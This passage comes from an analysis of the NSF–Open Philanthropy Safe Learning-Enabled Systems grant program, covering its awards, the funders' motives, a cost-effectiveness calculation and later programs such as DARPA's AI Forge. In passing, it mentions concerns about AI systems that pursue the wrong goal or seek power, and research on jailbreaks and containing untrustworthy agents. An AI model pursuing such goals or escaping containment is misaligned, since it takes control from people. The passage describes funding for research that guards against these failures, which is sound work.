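NSF does not appear to have published a similar announcement for the second round, so only some of the awards can be identified. The three that are easiest to trace have much the same subjects as the first round:

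- At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang is developing ways to test and repair the software of self-driving vehicles in traffic situations that nearly end in a collision. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists the award as running from October 2024 to September 2027.
- At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis is combining systems that learn a model of their environment with systems that learn without one. The award covers the same three years.
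- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, presented a project on networks of AI agents for uses such as driving, warehouses and wildfire prevention. The project is missing from NSF's first-round list, so it probably belongs to the second.

Daniel Brown of Utah and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State probably also won second-round awards, since neither university is on the first-round list. Their workshop talks were close to Dewey's interest in reward learning, so the second round may have been a little closer to Open Philanthropy's interests. It's hard to be confident with so many awards missing.

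The Georgia Tech award also shows how easily applicants could adopt the program's language. Its abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, begins by repeating parts of NSF's call almost word for word, including a sentence about the limits of testing a system on a fixed set of data. Researchers often echo a funder's wording, and the project may be excellent, but the repeated wording isn't evidence that the program changed what the applicants wanted to study. Vamvoudakis already counted safe autonomous systems among his areas of expertise.

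### What each partner wanted from the program

The mix of projects is less surprising if NSF started the program with robots in mind, as *Science of Safe AI* suggests. The workshop report also describes the selected research as work on the safety of autonomous systems that use learning algorithms. The call was much broader, and also mentioned medicine, criminal justice, finance, and general-purpose learning systems that others could later adapt to many uses.

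The partners could therefore agree on the wording of the call while caring about different parts of it. Someone worried about autonomous vehicles wants to prevent crashes. Karnofsky was concerned with future systems powerful enough to transform the world, and in 2016 he did not think the risks he described applied to the AI of the time. To him, research on a robot would matter mainly if its methods could be applied to those future systems, or if the researchers later went on to study them.

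By 2025 some of the people running the program also wanted to widen it. The ASSET Center, which hosted the workshop, said the themes were meant "to broaden the scope of SLES" (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems). The organizers set up a working group on attacks and defenses for language models and AI agents, although NSF had excluded security against adversaries from the original call. They also noted that safety was as important for chatbots as for robots but was less well defined for chatbots.

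These changes brought the discussion closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns, but Open Philanthropy seems to have had little influence on them. The workshop's participant list includes Littman and two of the four program directors named in NSF's call, but nobody from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

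## How the grant compares with Open Philanthropy's other AI safety funding

The NSF program was one of several ways Open Philanthropy funded technical safety research in 2022 and 2023. The table lists it alongside four other grants from those years.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the deep-learning alignment call | Research on aligning deep learning systems | $16,604,737 (as updated in 2025) | April 2022 | Open Philanthropy's staff |
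| Center for AI Safety | General support | $5,160,000 | November 2022 | The center |
| Redwood Research | General support | $5,300,000 | After August 2022 | Redwood |
| National Academies | Study of machine learning in safety-critical environments | $309,441 | 2022 or 2023 | The National Academies |
| NSF | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $5,000,000 | April 2023 | NSF |

Open Philanthropy's staff picked individual projects in only one of these five cases. General support lets the recipient spend the money as it thinks best, so letting NSF choose the projects was less of a departure than it first appears. But the Center for AI Safety and Redwood, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy describes as "focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests," already worked on the problem Open Philanthropy cared about, while NSF had no such focus. Open Philanthropy could also adjust its support for a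 nonprofit over time. It gave the Center for AI Safety another $5.9 million in 2023, including an "exit grant" that October.

The smallest grant in the table is the closest in subject to the NSF program. Open Philanthropy paid the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study machine learning in settings where a failure could injure or kill people. Open Philanthropy has therefore put money meant for risks from advanced AI into fairly conventional safety engineering at least twice, both times through an established scientific institution.

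### The budget in 2022 and 2023

*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that the organization recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021. Its available assets lost almost half their value in 2022, but its grantmaking on long-term risks, including AI, still grew. Berger explained that the number and size of good opportunities had historically been the main limit on this spending, and that these areas could now use more money.

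The next year's review, Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), adds that Open Philanthropy lifted its pause on new catastrophic-risk commitments early in 2023. After FTX collapsed, it also raised the standard such grants had to meet. In 2023, its catastrophic-risk work grew more in staff than in money.

NSF opened its program in late February 2023, at about the time the pause ended. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money before the pause, made an exception during it, or approved the grant soon after it ended. It went ahead even though money was much tighter than when the talks began, perhaps because its leaders thought highly of the program or did not want to back out after a year of negotiating with a federal agency.

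The budget change also affects which motives are plausible. In early 2022 money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, so a partner that could find projects would have been especially useful. By April 2023 the prospect of $15 million in federal money had become relatively more attractive.

### Open Philanthropy could already reach professors

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients of the 2022 call. All worked at academic institutions except Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The academics included David Blei at Columbia, Chelsea Finn at Stanford and Dan Klein at Berkeley. If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000, not far below the $800,000 limit on NSF's smaller projects.

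The application was also quicker than NSF's. Open Philanthropy asked for a project description of two to five pages, while NSF allowed fifteen. Proposals were due on 10 January 2022, and staff expected to decide by late March after two stages of evaluation. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years, and anyone could apply, including people in industry and researchers outside the United States.

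Unlike applicants to the NSF program, these applicants had to explain how success would help prevent specific failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would leave humanity with little influence over the future. One such failure was a system that keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. The staff said they would examine these explanations critically.

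By Hendrycks's account, the talks with NSF began at about the time Open Philanthropy was evaluating these proposals, so it already had another way to fund professors. Its own call for proposals also gave it more control over what they studied than the NSF program did. NSF must have offered something else, and the most visible difference is in the disciplines its program reached.

Open Philanthropy limited its call for proposals to large neural networks and to four research directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI systems truthful. It advertised on the Alignment Forum, a website for people who already work on AI alignment. An engineer who proves that aircraft controllers are stable was quite likely to read NSF's announcements, but would probably not have seen Open Philanthropy's call and would have struggled to fit a proposal into it.

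The two competitions seem to have reached largely different people. At the University of Illinois, for example, Open Philanthropy's call funded Daniel Kang's work on human feedback, while NSF funded Hovakimyan, the mechanical engineer working on autonomous systems. Pappas, Matni and Vamvoudakis, three other engineers in NSF's program, are not on the list of the call's recipients either.

NSF could also offer academic standing and ready-made peer review, which foundations value. Leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations met NSF officials in September 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* lists NSF's credibility, scale and review process among the attractions of working with it. The participants were describing partnerships in general, and their main example was a wildfire program that NSF runs with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation.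 The partners shared the review in that program, whereas Open Philanthropy had only been allowed to observe the review for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

Open Philanthropy was also experimenting with relying on other grantmakers' judgment at the time. In 2022 it ran a $150 million Regranting Challenge, which added money to the budgets of strong programs at other grantmaking organizations. The largest recipient was Development Innovation Ventures, a program of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), so Open Philanthropy contributed to federal grantmaking outside the NSF as well. But the challenge was meant for subjects that Open Philanthropy's own programs didn't cover, and it had a program on AI. Turmoil at USAID had halted Development Innovation Ventures' work by March 2025, which shows the risk of such partnerships.

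### How good the program's research had to be

Federal money could have justified the partnership even if NSF's projects were worse than those Open Philanthropy would have chosen. A simple calculation of how much worse they could be assumes a $20 million program, with $5 million from private funders and $15 million from NSF.

Let *p* be the share of NSF's $15 million that would have gone to similar research anyway. Let *q* be the value of a dollar spent in the program, relative to a dollar in Open Philanthropy's best direct grants. The partnership then produces 5 + 15(1 − *p*) million dollars of additional safety research, including the private contribution. Multiplying this by *q* gives its value, which has to match the $5 million that Open Philanthropy could have spent directly. The break-even point is therefore:

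*q* = 5 / (5 + 15(1 − *p*))

For this grant to do as much good as the best direct grants, NSF's projects need to be only 25 percent as valuable per dollar as those grants if none of the federal money would otherwise have gone to similar work. That threshold rises to 100 percent if all of the federal money would have gone to similar work anyway.

The calculation treats private and federal dollars in the program as equally productive. It leaves out staff time, academic standing and any researchers who stay in the field afterwards. It also assigns no value to the other research that NSF gave up to pay for the program, which favors the partnership because NSF might have spent the money on something useful, including other computer science. The last column below instead values each displaced dollar at 10 percent of a dollar in the best direct grants.

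| Share NSF would have spent anyway (*p*) | Additional safety research | Break-even *q*, displaced research worth nothing | Break-even *q*, displaced research worth 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | $12.5 million | 40% | 46% |
| 1 | $5 million | 100% | 100% |

Neither *p* nor *q* is known. Hendrycks's description of Open Philanthropy's support as "essential" suggests a low *p*. But NSF already funded work on the safety of cyber-physical systems, and several grantees were continuing established research that NSF might well have supported through other programs. A value of *p* near the middle seems more likely than either extreme.

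The first eleven awards give a rough way to think about *q*. Suppose they were equal in size, the two projects on generative models were as valuable as Open Philanthropy's best direct grants, and the other nine were a quarter as valuable. The average would be about 39 percent, and the partnership would come out ahead even if *p* were a little under one half (still ignoring the displaced research). If the other nine were worth nothing to Open Philanthropy, the average would fall to 18 percent, and the partnership would lose even if every federal dollar were additional. The case for the partnership therefore depends heavily on whether research on robots and control systems helps with advanced AI.

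Comparing the NSF grant with Open Philanthropy's best direct grants also sets a high standard. Open Philanthropy was later disappointed with some of its technical grants, and if its next $5 million would otherwise have gone to projects of only average quality, NSF's projects could have been a better use of the money without matching the best direct grants.

Open Philanthropy later made a similar argument about other people's money. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that the opportunities Open Philanthropy could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Some of the reasons it gave apply mainly to policy groups, which benefit from having varied funders. The paper shows that Open Philanthropy thought seriously about bringing in other funders, but it was written for private donors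 more than two years after the NSF grant, so its estimate can't be applied to federal research money.

### Open Philanthropy's later technical funding

Open Philanthropy's next large effort in technical safety resembled its 2022 call more than the NSF program. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published in 2025, covered 21 research areas and offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and its own staff evaluated the applications. The staff acknowledged that the list of research areas favored subjects they knew and was not meant to be an objective ranking of what mattered most.

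A professor could start with a 300-word expression of interest and hope for a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy still wanted to bring academics into the field, and new faculty could ask for money to start a laboratory. It especially prioritized work on jailbreaks and other tests in which one team tries to defeat another's safeguards. NSF had excluded much of this work. Two research areas, grouped as "trust from first principles," were closer to NSF's interest in rigorous guarantees.

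In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 but had been "too slow" to expand this funding. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the organization had been slow to see that more capable AI models were making technical research more productive.

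Berger did not mention the NSF program. Its first projects had been running for little more than a year, so they are unlikely to have caused much of the disappointment. Open Philanthropy dealt with its staff shortage by building up its technical team under Favaloro.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building have since grown to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 70 times the NSF grant. It also still funds professors directly. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a recent $412,500 grant to a team led by Poupart.

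### No renewal, and a new federal program

Open Philanthropy and NSF do not appear to have renewed their partnership. Neither has announced another round beyond the two NSF originally planned, or a successor program with the same partners. NSF is still interested in private money, since it set up an office in 2024 to arrange partnerships, including with foundations. But some foundations at a 2025 meeting worried that federal funding could change from one budget to the next.

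NSF's main new effort in this area is AI Forge, a program of university research on AI for national security. NSF developed it with DARPA and works closely on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI. The agencies announced it on 1 June 2026, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). The program covers interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators intend) and robustness against deliberate attack.

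Some of the work DARPA asks for in its guide for researchers is closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than most of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards were. It includes ways to deal with systems that learn the wrong goal, and secure containment of AI agents that may not be trustworthy. But DARPA's purpose is to develop AI that the military and intelligence agencies can rely on, and the first awards last only twelve months, with a budget limit of $1.5 million.

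Private companies are involved in AI Forge, but there is no sign of philanthropic money. Eight leading AI companies attended a January 2026 workshop that helped set the research agenda, and DARPA hopes to create ways for such companies to invest in the research. NSF says that universities, companies and government will together "fund, guide and manage" the projects, which could include corporate money. But GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, lists 13 sponsors on its *About AI Forge* page, and all are government bodies. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that handles the awards, passes applications to a governing council for selection.

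AI Forge shows that by 2026 the federal government was willing to pay for research on controlling advanced AI without a foundation's help. But it is weak evidence about what NSF would have done alone in 2023, because the program carries out a White House plan published in July 2025 and gets much of its support from defense agencies.
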